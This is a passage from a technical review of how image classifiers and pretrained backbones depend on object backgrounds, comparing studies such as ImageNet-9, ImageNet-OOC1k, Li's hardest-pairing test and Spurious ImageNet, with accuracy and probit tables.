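| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 79.5% | 75.3% | 9.5 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

More accurate models lose less accuracy when real backgrounds are swapped in. The correlation between accuracy on unaltered images and the drop in accuracy is −0.81, and it is still −0.71 after conversion to probits. This is better evidence than the ImageNet-9 comparison because it covers more models and a wider range of designs.

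There are clear exceptions. MobileNet V3 and VGG 19 have nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images, yet MobileNet V3 loses 24.3 points on real backgrounds and VGG 19 loses 16.1. ViT-L is more accurate than either but loses more than VGG 19. SwinV2-B, also a transformer, loses only 12.9 points, so being a transformer does not explain ViT-L's loss. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), transformers did well on images with greyed-out backgrounds. The models that lost the most were SimCLR, which is self-supervised, and ResNets trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to an image.

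The drop on real backgrounds can also be split into two steps. The first, from the unaltered photograph to an abstract background, removes the scene and introduces the effects of cutting out the object. In probits, the drop in this step tends to be smaller for more accurate models (a correlation of −0.82). The second step, from an abstract background to a real one, compares two composites of the same objects, so much of the effect of cutting cancels. The correlation for this step is only −0.15, and AlexNet and ConvNeXt-L both drop by 0.14 although their accuracies differ by 26.7 points. More accurate models in ImageNet-BG are therefore better at recognising a cut-out object without its own scene, but a wrong scene harms their performance about as much as it does that of weaker models. Without composites on same-class backgrounds, it is impossible to tell how much of their advantage in the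 first step comes from needing the scene less and how much from tolerating rough cut-outs.

The loss in accuracy depends partly on which objects are cut out. Piekarek and Szyc rated each class by how well its objects can be moved to another background, considering their detail, cropping, size and distinctiveness. On real backgrounds, ConvNeXt-L, the most robust model, loses 9.5 points over all classes but 4.9 over the top-rated classes. On abstract backgrounds, the corresponding losses are 5.3 and 1.6 points. Averaged over the 13 models, accuracy on maypoles falls from 98.4% to 10.2% on real backgrounds, and the results are almost as bad for seat belts, bearskin hats and basketballs. People may also find it hard to name a thin pole or a strap cut out of its photograph.

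Some classes are easier to recognise on a new background, even when average accuracy drops. Accuracy on loudspeakers rises from 62.2% to 80.1% on real backgrounds, and accuracy on hooks rises from 35.9% to 67.3% on abstract ones. One likely reason is that the original photographs contain other objects that the classifier could label instead.

Bersch and colleagues tested a larger group of current models with a finer range of backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points when objects were placed on black, white or noise. For real scenes, they ranked backgrounds by how similar the background's class is to the object's, using the weights that ten ImageNet classifiers had learned for each class. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar backgrounds to the least similar. Every image in this comparison is a composite, so the effect of pasting cannot easily explain the decline.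 The decline also remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size, position and edge contrast. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background.

### Ten backbones with the context painted grey

The same question applies to backbones, which are pretrained networks that output numerical features of an image, rather than a label, for other programs to use. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) tested ten backbones on retrieval, which means finding matching objects in a large collection.

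The researchers took objects from COCO, a set of everyday photographs with an outline around each object, and painted everything outside the outline grey. They ran the edited image through the backbone and averaged the features over the object's area only. They looked for the closest match among about 845,000 objects in unedited photographs, and counted it as correct if it belonged to the same category. The edited and full images differ only in the pixels outside the object, so any loss of accuracy must come from those pixels. The researchers use "object-only retention" to mean the share of full-image accuracy that remains.

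Retention ranged from 28% to 67%. DINOv2-G, a very large self-supervised transformer, had both the highest full-image accuracy and the highest retention, with accuracy falling from 88.2% to 59.3%. But higher full-image accuracy did not always mean higher retention. ConvNeXt-L kept 66% of its 68.2% full-image accuracy, while SigLIP2-512, trained on images and captions, kept only 55% of its 85.8%. Retention can also make a weak backbone look better than it is. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, kept 57%, but its full-image accuracy was only 24.1%, and Meivar and Avidan consider its ratio unreliable.

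They repeated the test with a linear classifier that sorted the objects into COCO's 80 categories, which is closer to ordinary image classification. This time, backbones with higher full-image accuracy did keep a larger share of that accuracy, with a correlation of 0.78, but the advantage disappears on the probit scale. DINOv2-G fell from 91.7% to 60.5%, a loss of 1.12 probits. DINO ViT-S/8, a much smaller and older relative, fell from 64.7% to 24.6%, a loss of 1.06. The correlation between full-image accuracy and probit loss across all ten backbones is about +0.3, so the more accurate ones show no sign of depending less on context.

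The ten backbones differ in design, size, training data and image resolution, and Meivar and Avidan do not claim to separate the effects of different pretraining objectives. They did compare a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size, both pretrained on ImageNet at the same resolution. The convolutional network kept 56.2% of its accuracy and the transformer kept 48.9%.

Object size had a larger effect than any of these design differences. Averaged over the ten backbones, retention was 20% for the smallest third of objects, 42% for the middle third and 80% for the largest. People also gain most from context when objects are small. Some of the accuracy is therefore lost because the network no longer has useful evidence from the scene, and relying heavily on context in this test is not necessarily a fault.

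Grey backgrounds also influence these networks. When the grey version of an object led to a wrong match, its features had usually moved towards those of objects photographed against plain backgrounds. About a third of the new errors were matches to kites, which people mostly photograph against the sky. To check whether the losses depended on using grey, the researchers pasted objects from a different collection into random real scenes. Accuracy fell for all ten backbones, and for eight it fell at least as much as with grey.

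Meivar and Avidan also reduced the dependence on backgrounds directly. They added a small trainable component to three backbones and trained it to make an object's features when shown with little context resemble its features when shown with more. Retention rose in all three, most in EVA-02-MIM (from 27.8% to 43.6%). None lost accuracy on full images.

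## Swapping in backgrounds chosen to mislead

Testing with random backgrounds can understate how strongly a classifier relies on the scene, because most of those backgrounds may do little harm. Suppose that, in the two-cue model, the object adds 1.5 to the score, nine in ten backgrounds subtract 0.1, and one in ten subtracts 1.5. Accuracy would be 93.3% if backgrounds had no effect. Random backgrounds lower it by only 5.6 points on average, but the most harmful ones lower it by 43.3 points, to chance.

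### Searching for the worst background

Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet-9. For 87.5% of objects, they found at least one background from another class that made a network return the background's class. When backgrounds were chosen at random, their ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L mislabeled 24.4% of composites.

Some backgrounds are much more misleading than others. The most effective insect background made this ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Few other insect backgrounds came close, but 67% of the objects were classified as insects on at least one insect background.

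The 87.5% figure comes from a search through many backgrounds, so it does not mean that the network usually follows the background. If each background had an independent 1% chance of changing the answer, a search through 300 of them would succeed for 95% of objects, and ImageNet-9 has 450 test photographs in every class. In ordinary photographs, the background misled the network only about 3% of the time.

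The paper does not compare how well the search works on more and less accurate networks. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because a new search for each network gives each one a different test.

### A fixed test for 40 classifiers

Li avoided this problem by choosing the backgrounds with one group of classifiers and testing another. Li used eight kinds of object from COCO (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and eight kinds of background (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds), with 100 examples of each. Each object appears once on each kind of background, in the centre and at the same size, for a total of 6,400 composites. To get one of the eight answers from an ImageNet classifier, Li summed the probabilities of the ImageNet classes that belong to each kind of object and took the kind with the largest total.

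A pairing gives each kind of object a different kind of background, such as trucks on sea and cats on grass. The 40,320 possible pairings all use the same objects and backgrounds equally often and differ only in which background each kind of object gets. Comparing two pairings therefore cancels much of the effect of cutting and pasting. It also cancels the effect of losing the original scene, since neither pairing keeps it.

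The experiment had four steps:

1. Li sorted the 40 classifiers by ImageNet accuracy and divided them into 20 pairs of neighbours. A coin flip sent one of each pair to the selection half and the other to the held-out half.
2. The selection half's results determined the hardest pairing, the one on which its average accuracy was lowest.
3. The held-out half classified the composites in the hardest pairing and in 200 random pairings.
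4. Li repeated the test with new photographs that had played no part in the choice.

Li's editing check pastes objects back onto their own surroundings. After this check, 18 of the 20 held-out classifiers remained for the first photographs and 14 remained for the new ones.

On the first photographs, accuracy fell from 49.8% over the random pairings to 42.4% on the hardest pairing. This is weak evidence because the hardest of 40,320 pairings will look harder than it really is on the photographs used to find it. Adjusted for the search, the lower bound on the drop was only 1.3 points. On the new photographs, which do not have this problem, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. A third set of photographs gave a drop of 7.1 points.

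Individual backgrounds chosen to mislead some classifiers also mislead others, so classifiers share some of their weaknesses to particular backgrounds. Li matched each object in the first set with the background photograph that most reduced the accuracy of the classifiers in the selection half. Fourteen held-out classifiers lost 11.8 points on these matches, compared with 6.6 on the hardest pairing.

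### Airplanes need the sky

Much of the drop comes from two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on sea. On the new photographs, the hardest pairing lowered accuracy by 22.9 points for airplanes and 13.9 points for trucks. No other kind of object lost more than 6.9 points, and cars, which were paired with clouds, gained 1.8.

The airplane results clearly show background reliance. Compared with the same airplanes on grey, the selection half lost only 5.5 points on sky and 4.2 on clouds, but at least 26.9 on each of the other six backgrounds. Rarity does not fully explain which backgrounds do the most harm, since 37% of COCO's airplane photographs contain a building. A distant building behind a runway may have a different effect from one that fills the background, as in these composites.

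Li also removed airplanes, trucks, buildings and sea from the test. The hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on the new photographs, with a lower bound of 0.6 points. Li had decided in advance to count a drop as real only if its lower bound was above 3 points, so the remaining pairings did not meet this threshold.

### More accurate classifiers lose less

Every held-out classifier that passed the editing check lost accuracy on the hardest pairing, but the more accurate ones generally lost less. The rank correlation between a classifier's ImageNet accuracy and its drop was −0.91 on the first photographs and −0.80 on the new ones.

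The table lists the 14 classifiers tested on the new photographs. It compares the hardest pairing with the average over all pairings, which is almost the same as the average over Li's 200 random pairings. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Extra training data | All pairings | Hardest pairing | Drop (points) | Drop (probits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
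| MobileNetV3-Small | 67.6% | No | 31.2% | 23.2% | 8.0 | 0.24 |
| VGG-16 | 73.4% | No | 49.6% | 38.5% | 11.1 | 0.28 |
| MnasNet 1.0x | 74.7% | No | 40.5% | 31.4% | 9.1 | 0.24 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.6% | No | 45.5% | 37.0% | 8.5 | 0.22 |
| LeViT-128S | 76.5% | No | 47.2% | 37.9% | 9.3 | 0.24 |
| FBNetV3-D | 78.7% | No | 46.9% | 40.6% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Antialiased ResNet-50 | 80.6% | No | 48.6% | 41.9% | 6.7 | 0.17 |
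| XCiT-S24 | 82.6% | No | 49.9% | 47.0% | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| ReXNet-R 2.0x | 82.6% | Yes | 55.0% | 47.7% | 7.3 | 0.18 |
| FocalNet-B | 83.8% | No | 52.9% | 51.5% | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 85.8% | Yes | 59.1% | 54.1% | 5.0 | 0.13 |
| PP-HGNetV2-B6 | 86.2% | Yes | 59.4% | 55.1% | 4.3 | 0.11 |
| MaxxViT-V2 Base | 86.6% | Yes | 59.0% | 56.7% | 2.3 | 0.06 |
| EVA Giant | 88.9% | Yes | 53.8% | 49.4% | 4.4 | 0.11 |

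The trend also holds in probits. The average drop is 62% smaller in percentage points (3.5 rather than 9.2) and 64% smaller in probits (0.088 rather than 0.245) for the five most accurate classifiers than for the five least accurate. The rank correlation between the drop in probits and ImageNet accuracy is −0.85. The choice of scale matters little here because most of the accuracies are near 50%, where a percentage point equals almost the same number of probits for every classifier.

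Li also identified the easiest pairing, on which the selection half was most accurate. The gap between the easiest and hardest pairings falls from 0.54 probits for the five least accurate classifiers to 0.21 for the five most accurate. So the more accurate classifiers are less sensitive to which background an object has. In the two-cue model, a stronger object signal alone would not produce this result. In ImageNet-BG, by contrast, real backgrounds did more harm than abstract ones, and the difference was about the same for weak and strong models.

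There are three reasons for caution. First, Li chose to examine this correlation with ImageNet accuracy after seeing the results. Li had fixed the hardest pairing, the 3-point margin and the main test on new photographs beforehand, but not the breakdowns by object and by training data or the third set of photographs.

The second is that an average near 50% can hide compression in the accuracies being averaged. A classifier that always recognised four kinds of object and never recognised the other four would score 50% on every pairing and show no drop, however it used backgrounds. Dogs are probably close to one extreme, since the background barely affected accuracy on them and 118 ImageNet classes count as correct answers for them, compared with one each for airplanes, horses and trains. Ruling this out would require each classifier's accuracy on each kind of object.

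The trend comes mostly from the less accurate half of the table. Among the seven classifiers with ImageNet accuracy of 82.6% or more, the correlation between accuracy and drop is only about −0.1 on either scale. Seven classifiers are too few to show that the trend stops there, especially as each drop is uncertain by about 3 points either way. But these results are much better evidence that classifiers rely less on backgrounds as accuracy rises from 70% to 82% than that this continues at higher accuracies.

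### Does extra training data help?

Five of the 20 held-out classifiers were trained on data beyond the standard ImageNet collection. On the new photographs, their average drop was 4.6 points, compared with 7.2 for the other 15. The difference was larger on the other two sets of photographs (3.3 against 8.0 points, and 3.5 against 7.7).

These averages do not show that the extra data caused the smaller drop, because all five classifiers are also among the most accurate. The table's two classifiers of comparable accuracy without extra data, XCiT-S24 and FocalNet-B, lost only 2.9 and 1.4 points. ReXNet-R 2.0x had extra data and the same ImageNet accuracy as XCiT-S24 but lost 7.3 points. This comparison includes too few classifiers to show that extra data is harmful.

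### Backgrounds graded by distance

Bersch and colleagues varied how misleading the background was. To build their test set, ImageNet-OOC1k, they removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with a neural network. The network often left parts of the object behind or created implausible structures, so a person supervised the filling, repeated it where necessary and rejected backgrounds that still looked wrong.

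The researchers then measured how far a background's original class is from the class of the new object. A classifier's final layer has a list of weights for each class, which determines how strongly each image feature counts towards that class. The distance between two classes is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is small when the classifier uses similar features to recognise both. The researchers standardised and averaged these distances over ten classifiers. On this measure, the classes nearest to "hen" are other birds.

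For each of 260 backgrounds, they ranked the possible objects from nearest to furthest and pasted in up to four examples from each of 918 classes, making 953,862 composites. They chose each object's size and position without regard to its rank, so objects ranked as distant were not systematically smaller or closer to the edge.

Average accuracy across the 35 models was 14.5 points lower for the furthest 25 ranks than for the nearest 25. Part of this drop reflects differences between the pasted objects. Adjusting for the difficulty of each cut-out and background, and for size and position, reduced the average drop to 9.9 points.

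The result depends on how one measures distance. Accuracy also declined with distance when the researchers took the class weights from classifiers trained on the features of three self-supervised models. But accuracy first fell and then rose when they measured distance in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, or used one of the self-supervised models to measure how similar photographs of the two classes were. Backgrounds therefore did more harm when they came from a class that classifiers recognise by features different from those of the object's class. Such backgrounds may not be the ones a person would consider unrelated to the object.

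### Do better models have a flatter decline?

Bersch and colleagues do not test whether the decline depends on ImageNet accuracy or model size. They fit a logistic regression for each model, whose slope measures how the odds of a correct answer change with rank, but they report only the range of slopes. Measuring the change in odds largely avoids compression, as the probit scale does. The odds fell by between 2.8% and 4.7% for every 100 ranks, so the steepest slope was 1.7 times the shallowest. Without a slope for each model, we cannot tell whether the more accurate models have the flatter slopes.

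One of the paper's other checks gives partial evidence. The researchers compared three groups of models to make sure the distance measure was not biased against the classifiers used to build it. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points for eight models that had contributed to the measure, 17.2 for six other ResNets and EfficientNets, and 13.3 for 21 models from other families, including the newer ConvNeXt and BEiT designs. The smaller drop in the last group could reflect progress, but the groups also differ in architecture and training, and the researchers did not form them to test for progress.

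The paper also reports how far accuracy fell for the eight contributors when other classifiers supplied the distances. Among vision transformers, it fell 14.2 points for the small ViT-S/16, 8.8 for the medium-sized ViT-B/16 and 9.4 for the large ViT-L/16. It fell 14.0 points for ViT-B/32, which is about the size of ViT-B/16 but cuts the image into coarser patches. For ResNet-50 it fell 10.5 points, and for the deeper ResNet-101 it fell 10.9. Of the three steps up in size, only the one from ViT-S/16 to ViT-B/16 came with a smaller fall.

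### When the network finds the object but gives the wrong answer

A network can misclassify a composite even when it has detected the object. Bersch and colleagues examined this in ViT-B/16, which divides an image into 196 patches. They applied the network's final classification step to each patch separately, at several depths, to see which class scored highest.

An error is "found but lost" if at least 20 patches favoured the correct class in the final layer but the network still gave another answer. ViT-B/16 made this error on 14.1% of 75,000 composites, which was about a third of all its errors. The correct class was among its top five answers in 98.7% of these cases and typically ranked second.

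The object's influence normally spreads to more patches as the image passes through the network. When ViT-B/16 was clearly right, the number of patches favouring the correct class grew from about two in the early layers to 142 at the end, although an object covers about a tenth of the image on average. In found-but-lost cases, the number reached only about 54. The class token, which the network uses for its answer, moved towards the correct class until the last layer and then away from it.

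To test whether the correct answer could be recovered, the researchers replaced the model's top prediction with the runner-up when the top two scores were close, the runner-up's patches formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were not similar. This raised ViT-B/16's accuracy by 5.7 points. They had chosen the thresholds on the same composites, so the gain on new images could be smaller. They then applied the rule unchanged to four other transformers.

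| Model | Accuracy on composites | Found but lost (share of composites) | Found but lost (share of errors) | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 46.3% | 5.7% | 11% | 0.9 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 33% | 5.7 points |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.7% | 8.2% | 20% | 1.1 points |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 17% | 1.9 points |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 31% | 1.9 points |

ViT-RelPos-B/16, which averages its patches instead of using a class token, makes this kind of error about as often as ViT-B/16, so the class token is not the only cause. The share of such errors does not rise or fall steadily with model size or with accuracy on the composites.

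Found-but-lost errors also explain little of the decline in accuracy with distance. As the background becomes less related to the object, most of the additional errors ViT-B/16 makes are on images where few patches favour the correct class. Using the patches better could correct some errors on composites at every distance, but the network would still recognise fewer objects on distant backgrounds.

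### Why the two studies suggest different amounts of progress

Li's results suggest substantial progress, while those of Bersch and colleagues suggest a weakness common to all current models. The results are compatible because Li compared the size of the drop with ImageNet accuracy, whereas Bersch and colleagues tested whether each model's accuracy declined at all. Every classifier that passed Li's editing check also lost accuracy on the hardest pairing, and the slopes in ImageNet-OOC1k are consistent with a considerable difference between better and worse models.

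The two studies also measure different effects of the background. Li compares the most harmful pairing with an average one, so the drop mainly measures the harm from an especially misleading background. In ImageNet-OOC1k, the nearest backgrounds come from classes similar to the object's and may help the model recognise it. The decline therefore includes the loss of this help as well as any harm from the distant backgrounds. If a model became less easily misled by backgrounds but still benefited from fitting ones, its drop in Li's test would shrink more than its decline in ImageNet-OOC1k.

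The choice of models also matters. Li deliberately included weak classifiers, which had the largest drops. Most of the 35 models in ImageNet-OOC1k are transformers, ConvNeXts or EfficientNets, and none is a very small network like MobileNetV3-Small. If reliance on backgrounds falls mainly as classifiers improve from weak to moderately good, as Li's table suggests, a comparison of mostly strong models would show little of that decline.

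## Testing models on backgrounds with the object removed

Removing the object tests more directly whether better classifiers also get more evidence from the background. In the two-cue model, background-only accuracy depends only on *b*, so it should rise if better classifiers get more evidence from the background and fall if they get less.

Backgrounds contain plenty of information about the label. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, trained the early network AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with the objects blanked out. AlexNet identified the missing object's class 14.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With the labels merged into 127 classes, AlexNet was much more accurate than human volunteers on backgrounds but 5.9 percentage points less accurate on objects.

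### Covering the object with white

Sehwag and colleagues covered each object with a white patch. The table shows how often seven of their 32 networks still identified the object. Both accuracies were measured on the study's 31,801 photographs.

| Network | Unmodified photographs | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
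| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt-50 (semi-weakly supervised) | 84.6% | 3.75% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on about a billion images | 87.4% | 5.88% |

With the object removed, ResNet-18 labeled roughly 280 photographs correctly and ResNeXt-101 about 1,870. For each step up in the table, the researchers found photographs that the stronger networks could label from the background and the weaker ones could not. On the probit scale, background-only accuracy rises by 0.81 from the first network to the last, compared with 0.49 for accuracy on unmodified photographs. The conversion is rough with 1,000 classes, but it gives no sign that use of the background grows more slowly than accuracy on unmodified photographs.

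Scores this low are sensitive to objects that the patches miss. ImageNet's boxes sometimes mark one ant in a photograph and leave out the others. Sehwag and colleagues argue that such mistakes affect every network, so comparing each one with ResNet-18 should largely cancel their effect. But a better network is also more likely to recognize a leftover ant. If 5% of the masked photographs still contained one of the objects, this alone could produce much of the rise.

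### ImageNet-9's tiled backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues manually removed test images that still contained objects, which makes Only-BG-T a cleaner test. Their five ImageNet-trained networks scored as follows, from least to most accurate on ImageNet: MobileNet-v3 (15.7%), EfficientNet-b0 (11.9%), ResNet-50 (17.8%), Wide-ResNet-50x2 (20.7%) and DPN-92 (20.6%). In linear fits, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy goes with 0.3 more points on Only-BG-T, compared with 1.2 on Mixed-Same and 1.7 on Mixed-Rand. The Only-BG-T slope is uncertain because EfficientNet-b0's low score reduces the correlation with ImageNet accuracy to 0.41.

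The networks trained on IN-9L show a steadier trend. Their background-only accuracy rises from 41.5% for AlexNet to 45.7% for VGG16-BN and never falls as accuracy on the original images rises. The increase is only 0.11 probits, while accuracy on the original images rises by 0.87 probits.

The scores of the IN-9L and ImageNet-trained networks are not comparable. An IN-9L network chooses among nine classes, so a random guess is right 11% of the time. An ImageNet-trained network chooses among 1,000, of which only 370 belong to the nine broad classes, so a random guess is right about 4% of the time. It may also label a beach "seashore" after the bird has been removed, which is reasonable but counts as an error. Xiao and colleagues take the lower scores of the ImageNet-trained networks as a sign that these networks depend less on backgrounds, but the difference in available classes could explain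 at least part of the gap.

### Photographs that need their background

Xiao and colleagues also estimated how many photographs a network could not classify correctly without the background. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9's original images on three versions of each test photograph: the original, the Mixed-Rand composite and the background alone. They counted the background as required if the network classified the original correctly but the composite incorrectly, which happened with about 35% of the photographs. The network classified some of these correctly from the background alone, but needed both object and background for the rest.

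"Required" here means only that this network failed when the object appeared on one randomly chosen background, usually from a wrong class. Another background might not have changed the answer, and another network might have recognised the object. Pasting also accounts for some of the failures. The network's accuracy falls from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, where the new background still comes from the right class, and to 53.6% on Mixed-Rand.

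The published accuracies also limit what this share can be for other networks. It is at least the drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand and at most the error rate on Mixed-Rand. It is therefore at least 34.9% for the ImageNet-trained MobileNet-v3 and at most 22.4% for the more accurate DPN-92. DPN-92 depends on the background in fewer photographs, even though it is better at classifying backgrounds alone. This could be because it makes more use of the object.

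### What a mask gives away

Covering an object does not remove all information about it, because the edges of the covered area can still show the object's size, which is a clue to its class. Xiao and colleagues measured this effect using networks trained on images without useful backgrounds. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on background-only images, and one trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 15%, compared with 11% for guessing. None of the five ImageNet-trained networks scored above 21% on Only-BG-T. Their training gave them no special reason to associate tiled rectangles with classes, but the size of the rectangle could account for some of their accuracy.

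An exact cut-out leaks more, because the hole has the object's shape. Xiao and colleagues compared a black rectangle over the object with a black silhouette, using the same ResNet-50 design and two training sets:

| Training set | Black rectangle | Black silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 original images | 32.9% | 42.2% |
| IN-9L | 34.0% | 55.8% |

Training on the larger IN-9L dataset hardly changes accuracy when a rectangle hides the object, but raises it by 13.6 points when the object's outline remains. The silhouette also leaves more of the background visible than the rectangle does, so the outline may not explain the whole difference between the two results. Still, researchers who tested only with silhouettes could mistake better recognition of shapes for stronger use of backgrounds.

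The choice of filler can also favour some models over others, as Meivar and Avidan found when they hid the background instead of the object. The self-supervised backbones DINOv2-G and DINOv3-L retained a share of their accuracy that was 9 to 12 points higher when the background was blurred than when it was painted grey, while the average change over ten backbones was 5.4 points.

### Filled-in scenes

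Filling the gap realistically avoids both the white patch and the obvious outline. On the 1,137 human-checked scenes of ImageNet-OOC1k, Bersch and colleagues found that six representative models named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average. Across all 35 models, that class was among the top five answers for up to about 40% of the scenes. This is well above the scores with white patches, but the images and the method of removal differ, so the comparison does not measure progress between 2020 and 2026.

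BEiT models, which are transformers, and ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional, had the highest background-only accuracy. CLIP and the older convolutional networks scored lower. Because convolutional networks appear in both groups, the basic type of architecture doesn't explain this order. BEiT and ConvNeXt are among the more accurate families on ImageNet, so the order fits the trend in the 2020 studies, although Bersch and colleagues did not test whether background-only accuracy is related to ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's low score is hard to interpret because CLIP was also much less accurate than the supervised models on the study's composites.

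Top-1 accuracy understates how much the models get from a background, because even their wrong answers reflect what they have learned about scenes. About 25% of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the labels. Many of the other wrong answers named something visible, such as "valley" for a mountain scene.

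Some classes are much easier to identify from the background than others. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) used automatic tools to remove the objects from ImageNet's validation photographs, then tested ConvNeXt-Base on what remained. Snorkel, bobsled, volleyball and gondola were among the easiest classes, and dog breeds were among the hardest. Accuracy tended to be higher for classes whose objects are small and off-centre, but the correlation was weak. Automatically filling in the removed area can leave traces of the object, as Bersch and colleagues found, so some of these scores may be too high.

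### Companions without the object

Real photographs that never contained the object don't need it masked out. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spurious ImageNet, a collection of such photographs with 75 for each of 100 ImageNet classes. Each photograph shows something that often accompanies the object, but not the object itself, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird, graffiti without a freight car or a flag without a flagpole.

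For each class, they compared these photographs with ImageNet validation photographs of the real object. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a model gives "hummingbird" a higher probability for a random hummingbird photograph than for a random feeder photograph. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of photograph scores 0.5. The table gives the average over the 100 classes for models available both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

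| Model | ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.892 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.848 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.845 | 0.905 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.867 | 0.919 |
| DeiT3-S | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| DeiT3-L | 0.863 | 0.895 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

Extra pretraining raises the scores of nine of the ten models, and the average gain over all ten is 0.055. Size matters less. Without the extra pretraining, the larger versions score between 0.003 lower and 0.022 higher than the next smaller one. Elsewhere in the study, the deeper ResNet-101 (0.748) scores lower than ResNet-50 (0.851). Among EfficientNets trained with 300 million extra images, B5 (0.924) scores higher than the much larger and more accurate L2 (0.914).

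ImageNet-21k probably helps because of its labels as well as its size. It has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a model learns to tell the companion from the object. More images without such labels do not always help. A ResNet-50 whose training included a billion Instagram images scores 0.850, almost the same as the ImageNet-only version, and both have an ImageNet accuracy of 81.2%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which leave out many companions, undoes part of the gain. ViT-B falls from 0.931 to 0.917 and ConvNeXt-L from 0.943 to 0.910.

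Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally less vulnerable to these companions. In their figures, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and AUC is 0.47 for the 23 standard models trained only on ImageNet and 0.67 for the 22 fine-tuned after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. This seems to contradict the finding that better models get more information from backgrounds.

The two-cue model resolves the contradiction. A feeder alone contributes *b*, and a hummingbird at a feeder contributes *m* + *b*. The difference is *m*, so the classifier's response to the feeder doesn't affect the AUC. If the hummingbird appears without a feeder, the difference is *m* − *b*, which still grows if the object evidence increases more than the background evidence. In the earlier example, *b* grows from 0.3 for the weak classifier to 0.5 for the strong one, yet the AUC rises from 0.71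 to 0.92 when both photographs contain the feeder, and from 0.64 to 0.86 when only the photograph without the bird does. A higher AUC is therefore good evidence that a classifier uses the object more relative to the background, but it is a poor indication that the background has lost influence.

A model can also have a high AUC for a class and still make many errors. A pretrained ConvNeXt-L has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labels more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". Its AUC for "puck" is 0.69, and it labels every photograph without a puck as "puck". The puck is so small in ImageNet's photographs that the models seem to have learned the hockey players and the rink instead.

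The way the researchers chose the photographs also affects comparisons between models. They kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks (an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) mistook it for the class in question. This favors photographs that these networks and similar ones misclassify, so a different kind of model could score higher without being better in general. The low scores of the ImageNet-only ConvNeXts may partly reflect this selection.

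### Larger CLIP models

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on CLIP models of four sizes, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. The distractors included 50 companion cues from Neuhaus and colleagues. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues found others by looking for internal features that contributed unusually strongly to wrong answers. Larger models consistently separated true images from distractors better. They also separated true images from unrelated ones better, which again suggests that much of the gain came from better recognition of the object.

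These models differed in more than size. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were trained on the same dataset, but the largest model, ViT-H/14, was trained on different data. The researchers had also used ViT-B/16 to find new distractors, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

The same study found that CLIP relied less on companions when it labeled images by comparing them with class names than when a linear classifier was trained on the same image features. The linear classifier must therefore have given more weight to the features that signal a companion. Longer class descriptions and different prompt wording made almost no difference to the errors from relying on companions.

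### Reading a background and using it

In ImageNet-9, background-only accuracy poorly predicts how much a network uses the background when the object is visible. EfficientNet-b0 has the lowest background-only accuracy of the five ImageNet-trained networks, yet its background gap is about twice that of ResNet-50. Across the five, networks that do better on backgrounds alone tend to have smaller background gaps, measured in probits, although the correlation of about −0.6 could be due to chance. The two-cue model assumes that *b* is the same with and without the object, and these results suggest that this assumption can be wrong.

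Neuhaus and colleagues provide more direct evidence by correcting a network. They identified 322 internal features in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that responded to companions, spread over 233 classes, and deleted their positive contributions to the class scores. The AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.6 points. Even if the whole drop came from those 233 classes, their accuracy would have fallen by less than 3 points. The network could usually recognize an object without these features, even though they often caused it to report objects that were absent.

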